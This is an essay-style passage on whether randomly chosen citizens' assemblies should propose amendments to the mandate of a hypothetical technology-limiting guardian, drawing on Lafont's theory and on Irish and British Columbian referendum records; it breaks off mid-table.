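Deference is blind in this sense when a person has no reason to expect the decision to fit their values, however much they know about the issue. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but a voter who knows nothing about pensions can avoid doing so by following a party whose values they share. A person can defer to an assembly freely and for a good reason, because they think it is likely to be right, and still defer blindly, since the right answer might go against everything they care about.

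Supporters describe assemblies as both a mirror of the public and a filter that improves its opinions. Lafont thinks neither description can justify binding power without giving up the benefits of the other. If assemblies deserve power because they filter well, some other group might filter better, such as one that included foreigners or, like a jury, excluded citizens with an obvious bias. If they deserve power because they mirror the public, the resemblance lasts only until members learn and change their minds, which is the point of convening them. She worries that assemblies could become "the ultimate usurpers", because they resemble the public so closely at first that people won't notice when they no longer do.

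Lafont also thinks that bypassing the public causes trouble later. The political theorist Philip Pettit imagines a country where lenient sentencing works well until an offender who received community service commits a horrific crime. Politicians then demand harsher sentences to win votes, so Pettit would put sentencing under a commission of experts and representatives of the people. Lafont replies that this only postpones the fight. She argues that demagogues couldn't bring back the death penalty in Europe because an overwhelming majority of Europeans have settled the question for themselves. A leak from one of the twelve laboratories would set off the same kind of politics. If only a hundred assembly members had ever thought hard about the exemption, hardly anyone outside the assembly would be ready to defend it.

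Lafont would rather use assemblies to inform public debate. A minority could cite an assembly's verdict as evidence that people adopt its view once they are informed. Where an assembly agrees with public opinion but current law is at odds with both, campaigners could use the verdict against officials who claim that voters don't understand the issue. And where the public has no opinion, as may happen with a new gene-editing technology, an assembly could alert people that somebody is about to make an important decision.

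Lafont's argument counts less than one might expect against giving an assembly the power of proposal, because she objects to assemblies whose decisions take effect without ratification by the citizenry. In 2020 she accepted a scheme by Ronald van Crombrugge in which citizens choose the subject, an assembly examines it, and the proposals that survive go to parliament. She acknowledges that such an assembly has some power to decide, since it can reject a proposal, but it doesn't bypass the citizenry. Similar reasoning would apply to an assembly that sent a virus exemption to a worldwide referendum, especially if a petition could start the process.

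Landemore's book *Open Democracy* describes something comparable, an assembly drawn by lot that is open to citizens' initiatives and connected to referendums on central issues. In a symposium on the book introduced by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, Landemore writes that the whole system needs mass votes to be legitimate, though she isn't sure how often. She and Lafont therefore disagree mainly about what happens between referendums. Landemore would let a body chosen by lot make ordinary laws. She argues that random samples produce proposals closer to what the wider public wants than elected parliaments do, because parliaments everywhere have far too many wealthy, educated men. Lafont could accept this and still object that once the members of a sample have changed their minds, they no longer speak for people who haven't.

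### Voters who take the assembly's advice

A referendum answers Lafont's objection only if voters make up their own minds, and most people asked about respiratory viruses would have little basis for a decision. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggested in 2012 that voters who want to stay passive on an issue could treat a mini-public as a trusted adviser and follow its recommendation. Lafont thinks this reintroduces blind deference in the referendum itself. She imagines a recommendation that wins 80% of the vote instead of 65% because passive voters copied the assembly. Opponents then face what looks like overwhelming public support, though part of it comes from people with no view.

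Her fourth premise seems too strong here. Suppose 80 of an assembly's 100 members backed the virus exemption. A voter who has no idea how they would have voted in the assembly can treat themselves as a random member of the public, with about an 80% chance of joining the majority. That gives them some reason to expect agreement, and Lafont defines blind deference as having no such reason at all. She concedes a very similar point to the philosopher Robert Goodin, who described a citizen convinced by a proof that majority rule, under certain conditions, gives people their way as often as possible. Lafont agrees that this citizen wouldn't be deferring blindly.

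The defence is much weaker when the assembly is divided. With a split of 52 to 48, the voter's chance of agreeing with the majority is barely better than a coin toss. The margin of error for a sample of 100 is about ten percentage points either way, so the vote doesn't show which side a deliberating public would favour. And a voter who knows that their values are unusual, perhaps because their religion forbids altering living things, can't treat themselves as a random member of the public. Lafont's objection applies fully to that voter, even if 80 members voted in favour.

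André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg recommend that people look into the arguments for themselves when they are ambivalent, when they disagree with the assembly, or when its vote was close. Lafont finds this entirely plausible and does not consider it blind deference. A ballot paper could come with the assembly's vote count and both sides' reasons, which would answer much of her objection for voters who read them.

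The reasons also matter because, as Lafont points out, people can't fit a bare verdict into the rest of their beliefs. Someone might favour editing human embryos because they think it harmless, or because they think the benefits outweigh the risks, and these reasons lead to different views on other questions. A guardian would need the reasons too, for instance to rule on the strain that reproduces very slightly outside its culture. An assembly that exempted such strains because it thought them harmless would presumably want the guardian to forbid that one, while an assembly that thought vaccines worth some risk might want it allowed.

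### Leaving proposals to people who can assess them

For someone worried about pandemics, the objection to a lottery is simpler: a mistake could kill millions of people. Suppose that the exemption would lead to vaccines that save 50,000 lives over its lifetime, and that a bad enough escape would kill 20 million. The exemption then saves lives on average only if the chance of such an escape is below

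50,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.25%

Suppose an exemption for dangerous research could lead to 20 million deaths. If the chance of that is 0.1%, the expected death toll is 20,000 and the exemption is worth having, but at 1% the expected toll is 200,000 and the exemption is a disaster. These figures are invented, but real decisions about such research could easily depend on differences of this size. Even a professional would find it hard to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. A hundred people new to the subject might not learn to do it in three months, and voters would then be choosing among options that nobody competent had selected.

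A critic of the futures assembly that John and MacAskill advocate argues that if random selection produced good decisions, companies could use it to design software and armies could use it to choose tactics, but the critic knows of none that do. Companies and armies presumably prefer people chosen for their knowledge, conscientiousness and intelligence, which a lottery ignores. Lafont, who opposes rule by experts, agrees that experts would seem a better option on complex issues than laypeople with a few days' training, if only the quality of the outcome mattered.

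Part of the reply is that a company or an army hires people to achieve an aim it already has, while citizens are often arguing about what the aim should be. The 0.25% threshold in the example depends on counting a death in an accident somebody permitted the same as a death from a disease nobody caused. Many people would disagree with that weighting, and expertise in virology gives nobody special authority to settle it. If deaths from the accident counted five times as much, the threshold would fall to 0.05%, and the exemption would fail even if the optimistic virologists were right about the risk.

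In *A militant defence of democracy*, Lafont calls proposals to hand decisions to the knowledgeable "expertocratic shortcuts". The essay *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?* sums up her complaint as a misalignment between the experts and the people who have to live with their decisions. Her example is a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. The mother is right, but she still owes him an explanation that takes his objections seriously, because otherwise he can only obey. Researchers can drop a discredited view and move on, but in politics the people who hold that view will also be subject to the law.

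This doesn't settle who should propose amendments, because experts could submit their proposals to a public vote too. Incentives seem to matter more. Many of the people best able to judge the virus exemption would be virologists, some of whom would want to work in the twelve laboratories. Regulators with no stake in the research might instead be too cautious, since the public would blame them for an outbreak but not for a missing vaccine. If either group alone could propose amendments, it could keep those it disliked off the ballot.

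The legal scholar Ethan Leib argues in the Mansbridge symposium that juries work partly because judges supervise them, and that other bodies of ordinary citizens may need a similar check. His argument supports an alternative that would suit the expert view, in which an assembly drafts the exemption and a panel of specialists can block it on stated safety grounds. If the assembly wrote a dangerous text one time in ten, and the panel missed one in ten of those, a dangerous text would reach the voters one time in a hundred. This assumes that the two bodies make mistakes independently, which they might not if they had listened to the same witnesses. The proposal also depends on whether lay people can judge such risks well enough to draft at all, which has to be settled by evidence.

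### Evidence too dangerous to share

A panel that has to give its reasons when it blocks an amendment "on stated grounds" may have to reveal dangerous information. Xiyue briefly warns that giving an assembly the details of a technical incident could create information hazards, which are risks that come from the spread of true information. For example, a biosafety specialist arguing that a crippled strain of a virus could recover might have to explain which mutations would let it, and that explanation would be close to instructions for restoring the strain.

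A large assembly is more likely to leak what it hears. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 63% for an assembly of 100 and 11% for a panel of 12 experts. Experts can also undergo background checks before appointment. If organisers removed every assembly member who failed such a check, the draw would no longer give everyone an equal chance of serving, and whichever government ran the checks could influence who sat.

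The assembly could draw 12 of its own members by lot to hear the dangerous evidence in private, which brings the risk of a leak back down to 11%. The other 88 would have to trust the 12, but they could question them and would know them fairly well by then. Much of the debate could also go ahead without the recipe. Members need to know that a strain might recover and how confident the specialists are, but they usually don't need to know which mutations are involved.

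In the remaining cases, the decision depends on a detail that nobody can publish. Letting experts propose amendments wouldn't solve this, because voters would still have to ratify an amendment without seeing the reason for it. If a closed body made the decision instead, the public would have to accept a rule whose justification it could never examine. The secrecy objection therefore counts against public ratification as much as against assemblies. Its importance depends on how many amendments rely on secret details, which nobody can know before there is a mandate to amend.

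### Slogans, and the interests of the living

The same critic of John and MacAskill worries that an assembly would favour whichever side had the best speakers and the most fashionable beliefs. Under an elected parliament, people who take no interest in politics can rely on a skilled representative to make their case. In an assembly, a sound but complicated argument might lose to a slogan. Arguments for keeping a technology limit may be especially vulnerable, since "this ban is killing patients" is easier to grasp than an argument about accidents that haven't happened.

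Politicians and referendum campaigns use slogans too. In the Mansbridge symposium, Landemore replies with a historical example. The Athenians found that gifted orators could capture their mass assembly, and in the fourth century BC they moved some of its powers to boards of lawmakers called *nomothetai*, which she counts among the bodies chosen by lot. On her account, they thought a lottery made demagogues less dangerous. Athens had no professional lobbyists and did not have to legislate on subjects as technical as virology, so the example is suggestive at best. Experiments on how members change their minds are a better test.

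The critic also complains that members would serve themselves and people like them. John and MacAskill hoped that members would have a reason to care about the future because they had long lives ahead of them. But nearly all of today's members who are still alive in 50 years will be old, so self-interest would make them care about pensioners then and give them no direct reason to care about anyone born in the meantime. Hardly any of them would have a personal stake in what happens after about 80 years. John designed the chain of audits to fill this gap.

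The critic cites the Irish assembly that began work in 2016, which recommended removing the constitution's protection for the unborn. Its members took evidence from people the law affected at the time, but could not hear from anyone not yet born. This example will persuade only readers who count a foetus as a member of a future generation, which was a large part of what people in Ireland disagreed about. The general complaint that living people cannot consult future generations is stronger, but it applies equally to senators, virologists and diplomats. It weakens the claim that an assembly would speak for the future, but gives no reason to prefer the alternatives.

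### The consent of states

A diplomat might object that a worldwide technology limit could well begin as a treaty, which under international law binds only the states that agree to it. Governments control the territory where the laboratories stand, and in a democracy they can lose office for accepting a limit. An assembly drawn by lot cannot give consent on anyone's behalf in this way. The political theorist Daniela Cammack makes a related point about individuals in the Mansbridge symposium. If everyone who wished to take part in a decision could have done so, we can fairly infer that those who stayed away were content to let others decide. We cannot infer this about the billions of people whom a lottery passed over.

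Small countries would have a further reason to prefer that states hold the power to propose amendments. If organisers allocated 100 assembly seats by population, India and China would together hold about 35, and a country of half a million people would have a 0.6% chance of getting one. In a treaty negotiation, that country has a delegation and can refuse to sign.

With a guardian, countries' consent would matter for loosening a limit as well as for tightening one. A tighter limit imposes a duty on every country, which is the usual reason for asking them to agree. A looser one exposes every country to a danger it hasn't accepted, because a virus that escapes from a laboratory in one country won't stay there. On this view, a government has as much right to be consulted about the exemption for twelve laboratories as about the original ban.

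All of this applies more to ratifying amendments than to proposing them. An assembly could write the exemption and states could decide on it. States can also agree in advance to a procedure and accept results they don't like. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can tighten the timetable for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, if majorities of both developing and developed countries are in favour. The result binds even the parties that voted against it. Founders of a guardian could ask states to accept amendments on similar terms. The analogy is imperfect because a country can leave the Montreal Protocol but might not be able to leave an agreement enforced by a guardian. In that case, one government's signature would bind all its successors.

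The consent of a state may also have little to do with the consent of its people. Lafont describes trade agreements that executives negotiate in secret, under the influence of powerful lobbies and without strong oversight by legislatures, so most citizens don't know there is anything to find out. She thinks assemblies could do more for democracy here than anywhere else, by working out which of the policies under negotiation the public needs to hear about, but she would not have them recommend one policy over another. A defender of letting assemblies propose amendments would go further, and could cite Mansbridge's remark that all representation is partial and that several forms of it can make up for one another's failures. Assemblies would be bad at speaking for states, and governments would be bad at raising questions they would rather avoid. That is a reason to let assemblies propose amendments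 and states ratify them, although states could still refuse every amendment.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Much of the dispute rests on predictions that can be tested, though no experiment will show whether following a majority of strangers is compatible with self-government, or whether a dictator's signature counts as a country's consent. If governments shelve most of what assemblies propose, then the right to force a vote is worth much more than the right to advise, and Xiyue's division of labour would leave citizens with little influence. If voters reject texts that an assembly backed by a wide margin, or vote without knowing what it recommended, then few of them are treating the assembly as the trusted adviser that MacKenzie and Warren describe.

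If the fear of slogans is justified, members will move towards the most fluent speakers, and researchers can check this by comparing members' beliefs before and after deliberation. On the expert view, lay people will misjudge unlikely catastrophes even with good briefings. Tests of this need to separate mistakes about the size of a risk from disagreements about how much risk is acceptable, because only the mistakes count in favour of experts. The diplomat's doubts are harder to test, but organisers have already tried drawing an assembly from the whole world, and their records show who accepted the invitation and whether any government took notice.

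## Do an assembly's proposals lead to change? Ireland's record

Ireland has gone further than most countries in letting randomly chosen citizens propose constitutional changes, so its record gives a fair idea of how often governments shelve such proposals. Two of the proposals, on same-sex marriage and abortion, became famous when voters approved them, but most of the others never reached a vote. None concerned an AI's rules or a catastrophic technology, so they apply to a guardian only by analogy.

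### From a parliamentary resolution to a referendum

The Irish process has five stages. Parliament (the Oireachtas) passes a resolution that sets the assembly's questions, and the Taoiseach (the prime minister) nominates a chair. The members hear evidence, vote and report. On the most contentious subjects, a committee of politicians from all parties then reviews the report and makes its own recommendations. If the government wants to go ahead, it drafts a bill, which both houses must pass. Finally, the people vote in a referendum, which passes with a simple majority.

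The Citizens' Assembly's website describes a commitment to consider the recommendations and respond to them publicly, but nobody commits to adopting them. Irish governments usually control a majority in parliament, so in practice ministers decide whether a recommendation reaches the ballot and how it is worded. The government therefore has the power to propose amendments, voters decide whether to ratify them, and the assembly advises.

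The first of these bodies, the Convention on the Constitution of 2012–14, had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair. The second, the Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18, had 99 citizens, with the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy as chair. Doyle and Walsh (2020), in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment*, trace both to bargaining over who would govern. In 2011 the Labour Party wanted same-sex marriage but its coalition partner, Fine Gael, had not committed to it, so they agreed to let a convention consider it. In 2016 Fine Gael promised an assembly on abortion, which helped its minority government win the support of an independent member of parliament.

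Parliament let the Convention, but not the Assembly, add topics of its own. The Assembly had more time for its hardest question, abortion. According to Carnegie UK's *Citizens' Assembly of Ireland*, it spent five of its twelve weekends on that question, whereas most constitutional questions before either body got one weekend.

### Abortion and same-sex marriage

The Eighth Amendment of 1983 gave "the unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's, which left Ireland with a near-total ban on abortion. In April 2017 the Assembly's members voted by 79 to 12 against keeping it unchanged. They then voted by 50 to 39 to replace it rather than delete it, and by 51 to 38 for a new clause authorising parliament to legislate on abortion. In a further ballot, 64% wanted abortion to be lawful without restriction as to reasons. According to The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed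 without restrictions*, the Assembly recommended allowing this up to 12 weeks of pregnancy, and abortion for socio-economic reasons up to 22 weeks.

The vote to replace the amendment confused many people, because campaigners had been calling for repeal. Carolan (2017), in *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*, explains that the members' choice made sense because an explicit clause would settle a legal question that repeal would leave open. Before 1983, several judges had suggested that the constitution already protected the unborn. If the clause were deleted, the courts might return to that view or treat the deletion as a decision against it, and parliament might face years of litigation over whether it could legislate.

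The parliamentary committee still preferred simple repeal. The Attorney General then advised the government to state parliament's power explicitly, which moved the text back towards the Assembly's version. In May 2018 about 66% of voters approved a one-sentence clause letting parliament regulate abortion by law. The government had published a draft of that law before the campaign, and in December parliament passed an act that largely followed the Assembly's recommendations.

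Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, calls the match between 64% of members and 66% of voters striking. The match is partly luck, since the result from a sample of about 90 voting members could easily have differed by several points. The two groups also answered different questions. The ballot paper asked only about the constitutional clause, and the similar question in the Assembly had received 57% support. But voters had seen the draft law, so many of them presumably knew that a Yes would lead to abortion on request.

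What the politicians ended up proposing is better evidence of the Assembly's influence. Carolan wrote in 2017 that the recommendations were more liberal than most members of the Dáil, the lower house, would have made on their own, and that a government proposal reflecting them would be a fairly clear sign of influence. The government made such a proposal a year later. For *Citizen-led Constitutional Reform* (2025), Quill interviewed members of the parliamentary committee and found that the Assembly had made them more confident about liberalising the law. The committee also filled gaps that the Assembly had left on rape, abortion pills and fatal foetal abnormalities. Interviews can't show what parliament would have done without an assembly. Doyle and Walsh credit the Assembly with shaping the new law, but think there was already pressure for some reform.

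Same-sex marriage is a weaker case for the influence of assemblies. In the Convention, 79% of members supported it, and 62% of voters approved it in May 2015. But Labour had backed it before the Convention met, and opinion was moving the same way elsewhere. The British parliament legalised it for England and Wales in 2013, and the American Supreme Court did so nationwide in 2015. Fine Gael came to support the amendment only after the Convention had voted. The Convention may have persuaded the party, or the party may simply have changed its position as two years passed.

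A reader commenting on the political science blog politicalreform.ie suggested that the assemblies gave governments political cover to hold referendums that their junior partners wanted without upsetting conservatives in the senior party. That could well be true of the marriage referendum, but it fits the abortion referendum less well, because an assembly used only for cover would not have made recommendations that went beyond what politicians expected.

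### What happened to the other recommendations

Doyle and Walsh, legal scholars who had both advised the Citizens' Assembly, counted 28 recommendations from the two bodies that required a constitutional amendment. Only three of them led to an amendment. The table sorts their list by each recommendation's outcome as of late 2020.

| Outcome by late 2020 | Number | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted: voters approved an amendment | 3 | Same-sex marriage; abortion; ending the offence of blasphemy |
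| Accepted by the government, but voters said no | 1 | Lowering the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21 |
| Partly carried out without an amendment | 1 | Electing the speaker of the Dáil by secret ballot |
| Delayed: the government promised or accepted an amendment, but held no referendum | 4 | Emigrants' votes in presidential elections; a lower voting age; constitutional status for the speaker; the same for parliamentary committees |
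| Delayed: the government wanted more study, or another assembly took up the subject | 5 | The clause on women in the home; gender equality; gender-neutral language; incitement to religious hatred; a role for citizens in nominating presidential candidates |
| Rejected by the government | 5 | Economic, social and cultural rights; two kinds of citizens' initiative; larger constituencies; looser government control over spending bills |
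| Ignored: no response | 9 | Three kinds of citizens' initiative; a lower voting age; emigrants' votes in general; fixed-term parliaments; referendums with more than two options; ministers from outside parliament; ministers giving up their seats |

Voters had therefore decided on only four of the 28, and approved three. More than two years after the Assembly reported, seven of its eight recommendations had received no answer.

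A large majority among the members did little to advance a recommendation. In the Convention, 94% of members wanted citizens to have a role in nominating presidential candidates, but the government asked a committee to look into it further. The proposal on candidates' minimum age passed by only 50% to 47%, yet the government put it to a referendum, where 73% of voters rejected it. Strengthening economic, social and cultural rights won 85% support, but ministers objected to the cost and to giving judges a say over public spending.

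Even the blasphemy amendment only partly followed the Convention's recommendations. In the Convention, 61% opposed keeping the offence as it was, and 53% wanted to replace it with a ban on inciting religious hatred. Only 38% wanted to remove it altogether. The government chose removal, and 65% of voters approved it in October 2018.

David Farrell, who had been the Convention's research director, gave a more favourable assessment on politicalreform.ie in July 2018, finding some progress on eight of the Convention's ten topics. His assessment differs mainly because he counted topics rather than recommendations, and included promised referendums and changes that needed no amendment. For example, the Dáil had adopted most of the Convention's ideas about Dáil procedures by rewriting its standing orders. A count of amendments misses this influence. But the promised referendums on the voting age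 and on emigrants' votes had still not taken place when Doyle and Walsh published their count two years later.

### The wording that voters rejected in 2024

One of the delayed recommendations eventually reached the voters in another form. Under Article 41.2 of the constitution, the state values a woman's life within the home and should try to spare mothers from having to take jobs that would make them neglect their duties there. In the Convention, 88% of members wanted to change the article. The government proposed simply deleting it in 2018, but a parliamentary committee slowed that plan, and in 2020 a new citizens' assembly on gender equality took up the question.

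Glennon describes how the text then changed. The assembly wanted to replace the article with gender-neutral language obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and in the wider community. The parliamentary committee kept that obligation, using the word "shall". The government's text said only that the state would "strive to support" care within families. A second amendment would have extended the constitution's protection of the family beyond marriage to "other durable relationships", which it did not define.

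On 8 March 2024, 67.7% of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9% rejected the care amendment (International IDEA, 2024). McMorrow (2024) reported in *In Ireland, voters reject referendums on definition of family* that the care amendment lost in all 39 constituencies and received the highest No vote in any Irish referendum.

The government may have lost because it had changed the assembly's wording. On the day of the count, a supporter of the amendments said the change had left some civil society groups unwilling to campaign as hard as they otherwise would have (The Echo, *Overwhelming no vote in family and care referendums*). The *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024) by Coimisiún Toghcháin, the Irish electoral commission, includes a survey in which 38% of those who voted No on the family said their main reason was that "durable relationships" was poorly defined. On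 care, 24% of No voters called the wording unclear.

But these voters were objecting to vague wording, and "reasonable measures" is also fairly vague. Ipsos B&A's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024), an exit survey of 3,557 people, also found No voters who saw no need for change or distrusted the government, and a stronger duty to support carers would be unlikely to have changed their votes. The survey underestimated the No vote in the family referendum by 11 points, probably because No voters were more likely to refuse an interview, so the reasons it recorded may not be typical. The blasphemy vote also shows that a government can discard much of an assembly's wording and still win comfortably.

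Glennon thinks it may be impossible to attribute the result to one cause, but puts more weight on the lack of detail. In 2018 voters could read the draft abortion law that would follow a Yes vote, whereas in 2024 the government had no comparable plan for what either amendment would change in practice. Voters also had little time to work out the effects themselves. The government approved the proposals about 13 weeks before polling day, and parliament passed the bills 44 days before it. The electoral commission now wants at least 16 weeks between publication of a text and the vote. More recently, a judge warned against "wishful thinking" in the wording of referendums (The Irish Times, *Beware of 'wishful thinking' in referendum wordings, says judge*, 2026).

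The 2024 exit survey also found that only about half of the voters interviewed knew there had been a citizens' assembly on gender equality. The rest could hardly have treated the assembly as a trusted adviser, as MacKenzie and Warren hope voters will, and those who knew about it were voting on a text it hadn't written.

### Support in the legislative majority

Doyle and Walsh explain the record by who has to agree to an amendment. In most countries, the legislative majority and at least one other body must agree. In Ireland, the other body is the voters. Recommendations succeeded when the public was already pressing for change and they didn't conflict with the governing majority's priorities. Governments disliked untested constitutional language, new spending, and anything that reduced the majority's power. The abortion and blasphemy amendments gave parliament more freedom to legislate, and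 the marriage amendment required only a limited change to the law. Citizens' initiatives would have let the public start a referendum without parliament's permission. The government rejected the Convention's proposal for them and ignored the Assembly's.

This finding is close to a truism if it means only that every successful recommendation had a majority in parliament by the end, since an amendment bill can't pass without one. It is more informative if it means that the majority was in favour before the citizens met, but the evidence for that is mixed. The blasphemy case fits this reading, since the minister responsible for the existing law already wanted the offence out of the constitution. But Fine Gael had not committed to same-sex marriage when it agreed to the Convention, and on abortion its manifesto promised only an assembly. In both cases the governing majority had been forced to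 face the question before it had settled on an answer. Doyle and Walsh allow for this, saying that nobody may know in advance how firmly a majority opposes a change, and that an assembly can show politicians that public opinion has moved.

Support from a parliamentary majority was also not enough to win a referendum. The government accepted the proposal on the age of presidential candidates, which hardly anyone had been asking for, and voters rejected it heavily. In 2024 every party in parliament except the socially conservative Aontú backed the two amendments, and voters rejected both.

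The way the government rewrote the care amendment better fits Doyle and Walsh's explanation, which they published more than three years earlier. A firm duty to support care might have cost money and let judges decide whether the state was doing enough, and the government replaced it with a duty to strive to do so. So it seems reasonable to expect ministers to weaken proposals of this kind as well as shelve them. But Ireland is small and fairly homogeneous, with a consensual political culture, and Doyle and Walsh warn against assuming that its experience would carry over to a large or polarised country.

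### Drugs, schools and AI since 2025

More recent proposals have mostly been delayed. A citizens' assembly on drugs made 36 recommendations in January 2024, but the parliamentary committee reviewing them did not publish its final report until June 2026. Barnett's *Irish Committee Recommends Decriminalising Drug Possession, But Current Government Isn't Convinced* explains that the assembly would have kept possession illegal. The committee went further and wanted to decriminalise possession for personal use entirely, according to the Oireachtas' *Joint Committee on Drugs Use publishes Final Report* (2026). The Christian Institute's *Oireachtas committee pushes to decriminalise heroin and cocaine for personal use* reports that the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, promised "very serious consideration" but added that decriminalisation doesn't guarantee lower consumption. This change needs only an ordinary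 law, not a referendum, so the government can't blame voters if nothing happens.

The previous government promised a citizens' assembly on schools, but its successor dropped the promise and set up a different kind of convention on education, so it avoided having to respond to an assembly. The minister, Hildegarde Naughton, defended this in The Irish Times' *Minister defends education convention as more appropriate than Citizens' Assembly* (2026), pointing out that people aged 8 to 24 would have an equal voice. That is an advantage over an assembly drawn from the electoral register. But by the Department of Education and Youth's count, 60 of the convention's 150 members are education stakeholders and another 30 work in schools or early years education. Most of the seats therefore go to people with a professional or organised interest in the outcome, which selection by lottery is meant to prevent.

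Parliament's committee on AI called for a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, which the broadcaster RTÉ covered in December 2025. The committee repeated the call in June 2026, and its vice chair, James Geoghegan, urged the government to act on it in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly in November, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers 'AI dividend tax credit' for businesses* (2026).

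### The same chain around a guardian's mandate

If founders copied the Irish process for the hypothetical ban on virus research, with a council of governments in place of parliament, the council could block the exemption for twelve laboratories by never asking an assembly about it. If an assembly did propose the exemption, the council could leave the report unanswered, as Irish governments did with nine recommendations. It could also change "strains that cannot reproduce outside a laboratory culture" to "strains of low risk", and voters might then reject the exemption because nobody could say what it covered. A referendum would let voters reject a bad proposal that the council supported, much as Irish voters refused to let parliament abolish its upper house in 2013, but it would not help a good proposal that the council had shelved.

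Irish governments preferred amendments that gave them more freedom. A technology limit restricts what governments may do, so a council with the same preference would probably be quicker to hold a vote on loosening a limit than on adding one. This is a guess about the general tendency, since some governments might want new limits because their rivals would have to obey them too.

Shelving an assembly's proposal would also do more harm under a guardian than it does in Ireland. Article 41.2 is still in the constitution after the 2024 vote, but the courts have given it little practical effect for decades. A guardian, however, would keep enforcing its ban. Deleting the ban might not solve the problem either, because, as with the Eighth Amendment, it could be unclear what the remaining rules implied. The guardian would then have to decide whether a broader clause about dangerous pathogens still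 prohibited the research.

One remedy is a duty to put an assembly's proposal to a vote, which British Columbia accepted in advance for its assembly on electoral reform. In Ireland, such a duty would have sent another 24 recommendations to the voters, though some of them overlapped. The duty would have to cover the assembly's text, because the 2024 care referendum would have satisfied a duty to hold a vote on the *subject* of a recommendation. It would also need a deadline and some means of enforcement, since Irish governments were already supposed to respond to every recommendation and often didn't. Founders could, for instance, write into the mandate that the guardian will accept no amendment from the council while an assembly's text is overdue for a vote, except in emergencies.

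Reviewers should be able to propose changes to an assembly's text, because the Irish committee improved the abortion proposal by working through cases that the citizens hadn't had time for. Reviewers could send their changes back to the assembly for approval, and if the members refused them, both versions could go on the ballot. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly voted 64 to 20 to allow referendums with more than two options, which would have made such a ballot possible there, but the government never replied.

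A duty to hold a vote could also produce more votes than people have patience for. Applying the duty only to texts that two thirds of members support would reduce the number, but judging by the Irish figures, it would cut the wrong ones. Two of the three amendments that voters went on to approve would have failed the test, since the abortion clause had the support of 57% of members and the blasphemy proposal 53%. The proposal on presidential nominations, which 94% supported, would have passed. It might work better to limit each assembly to one or two compulsory votes and let the members choose which proposals to use them on.

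## How high should the bar for ratification be? British Columbia's referendums

Before its citizens' assembly met, the Canadian province of British Columbia promised a referendum on any new voting system the members recommended. Ministers could not shelve or rewrite the proposal, as Irish ministers often did, so the members had full power of proposal. The government required 60% of the vote for ratification, and the proposal failed in May 2005 with 57.69%. The founders of an AI guardian would also have to decide how large a majority an amendment needs. British Columbia is an imperfect analogy for them, because a bad voting system is far easier to fix than an escaped virus.

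### An assembly on voting systems

Two odd elections had damaged confidence in first-past-the-post, the system in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its seat. In 1996 the New Democratic Party (NDP) stayed in power although the Liberals had won more votes. In 2001 the Liberals took 77 of the 79 seats with about 58% of the vote. They had promised before that election to create an assembly on electoral reform, and Gordon Campbell's new government set one up.

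The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Making Every Vote Count* (2004) describes how the assembly's members were chosen. Organisers wrote to 23,034 randomly chosen voters, and about 7% replied that they were interested. Staff then held meetings around the province and drew one man and one woman for each district from a hat. The draw produced no members from the First Nations, so the organisers held another for two Aboriginal members. Accounts give the assembly's size as either 160 or 161. Redekop's *An Assessment of the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform* (2005) explains that the chair brought the total to 161 and that one person later resigned without being replaced. According to Lang, the members' formal education ranged from six years of schooling to an Oxford doctorate.

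They spent six weekends in early 2004 learning how electoral systems work. They held 50 public hearings in May and June, and also received 1,603 written submissions. In the autumn they worked out two alternatives in detail. One was a mixed-member system, in which voters elect local representatives and parties receive extra seats to make the overall result proportional. The other was the single transferable vote (STV), in which each district elects several representatives and voters rank the candidates. If a voter's favourite candidate has more votes than needed to win, or too few, some or all of that vote moves to the voter's next choice, so parties end up with seats roughly in proportion to their support.

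The members preferred STV to the mixed system by 123 votes to 31, and agreed by 146 to 7 to recommend it to the province. *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies* (French 2012) gives reasons for caution about that near-unanimity. Most speakers at the hearings had wanted the mixed system. On the first day, the assembly's research director had given a lecture contrasting adversarial politics under first-past-the-post with consensual politics elsewhere, and one observer thought that staff had helped to fix the members' core values early. Ontario's assembly, which worked in much the same way with different teachers, chose the mixed system. Another equally representative group in British Columbia might therefore have proposed something different. That is a good reason to let the public vote on an assembly's text, but it doesn't settle how large the majority should be.

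### A near miss, then a heavy defeat

The government required STV to win at least 60% of valid votes across the province and a majority in at least 48 of the 79 districts. Elections BC's *Statement of Votes* (2010) shows that STV won majorities in 77 districts but fell 2.31 percentage points short of the provincial threshold. If about one voter in 43 had switched from No to Yes, British Columbia would have changed its voting system.

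Pilon (2010), in *The 2005 and 2009 Referenda on Voting System Change in British Columbia*, argues that the government set up the referendum to disadvantage reform. The 60% rule had no compelling legal or historical precedent, and many observers thought Campbell had conceded it to opponents of reform in the cabinet. The government spent $5.5 million on the assembly but only $800,000 on publicity for the referendum. Pilon also points out that the Liberals had won nearly every seat in 2001 with about the same share of the vote that failed to change the system in 2005. Other scholars deny that the rules were meant to ensure defeat, and the legislature had approved them unanimously. The 60% rule allowed first-past-the-post to survive with the support of 42% of voters.

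Campbell's government said that voters had lacked a map of the new districts, promised to provide one, and later gave each side $500,000 for a second campaign. A commentary in the magazine Policy Options called the original thresholds too high, but the government kept them. In May 2009 STV received 623,420 of 1,594,770 valid votes, or 39.09%, and won majorities in only eight of 85 districts. This time first-past-the-post had enough support to meet both thresholds.

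The table compares British Columbia's three referendums on its voting system with one each in Ontario and Prince Edward Island.

| Referendum | Who drafted the proposal | Required for change | Vote for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2005 | Citizens' assembly | 60%, plus majorities in 60% of districts | 57.69% |
| Prince Edward Island, 2005 | Appointed commissions | Supermajority | 36% |
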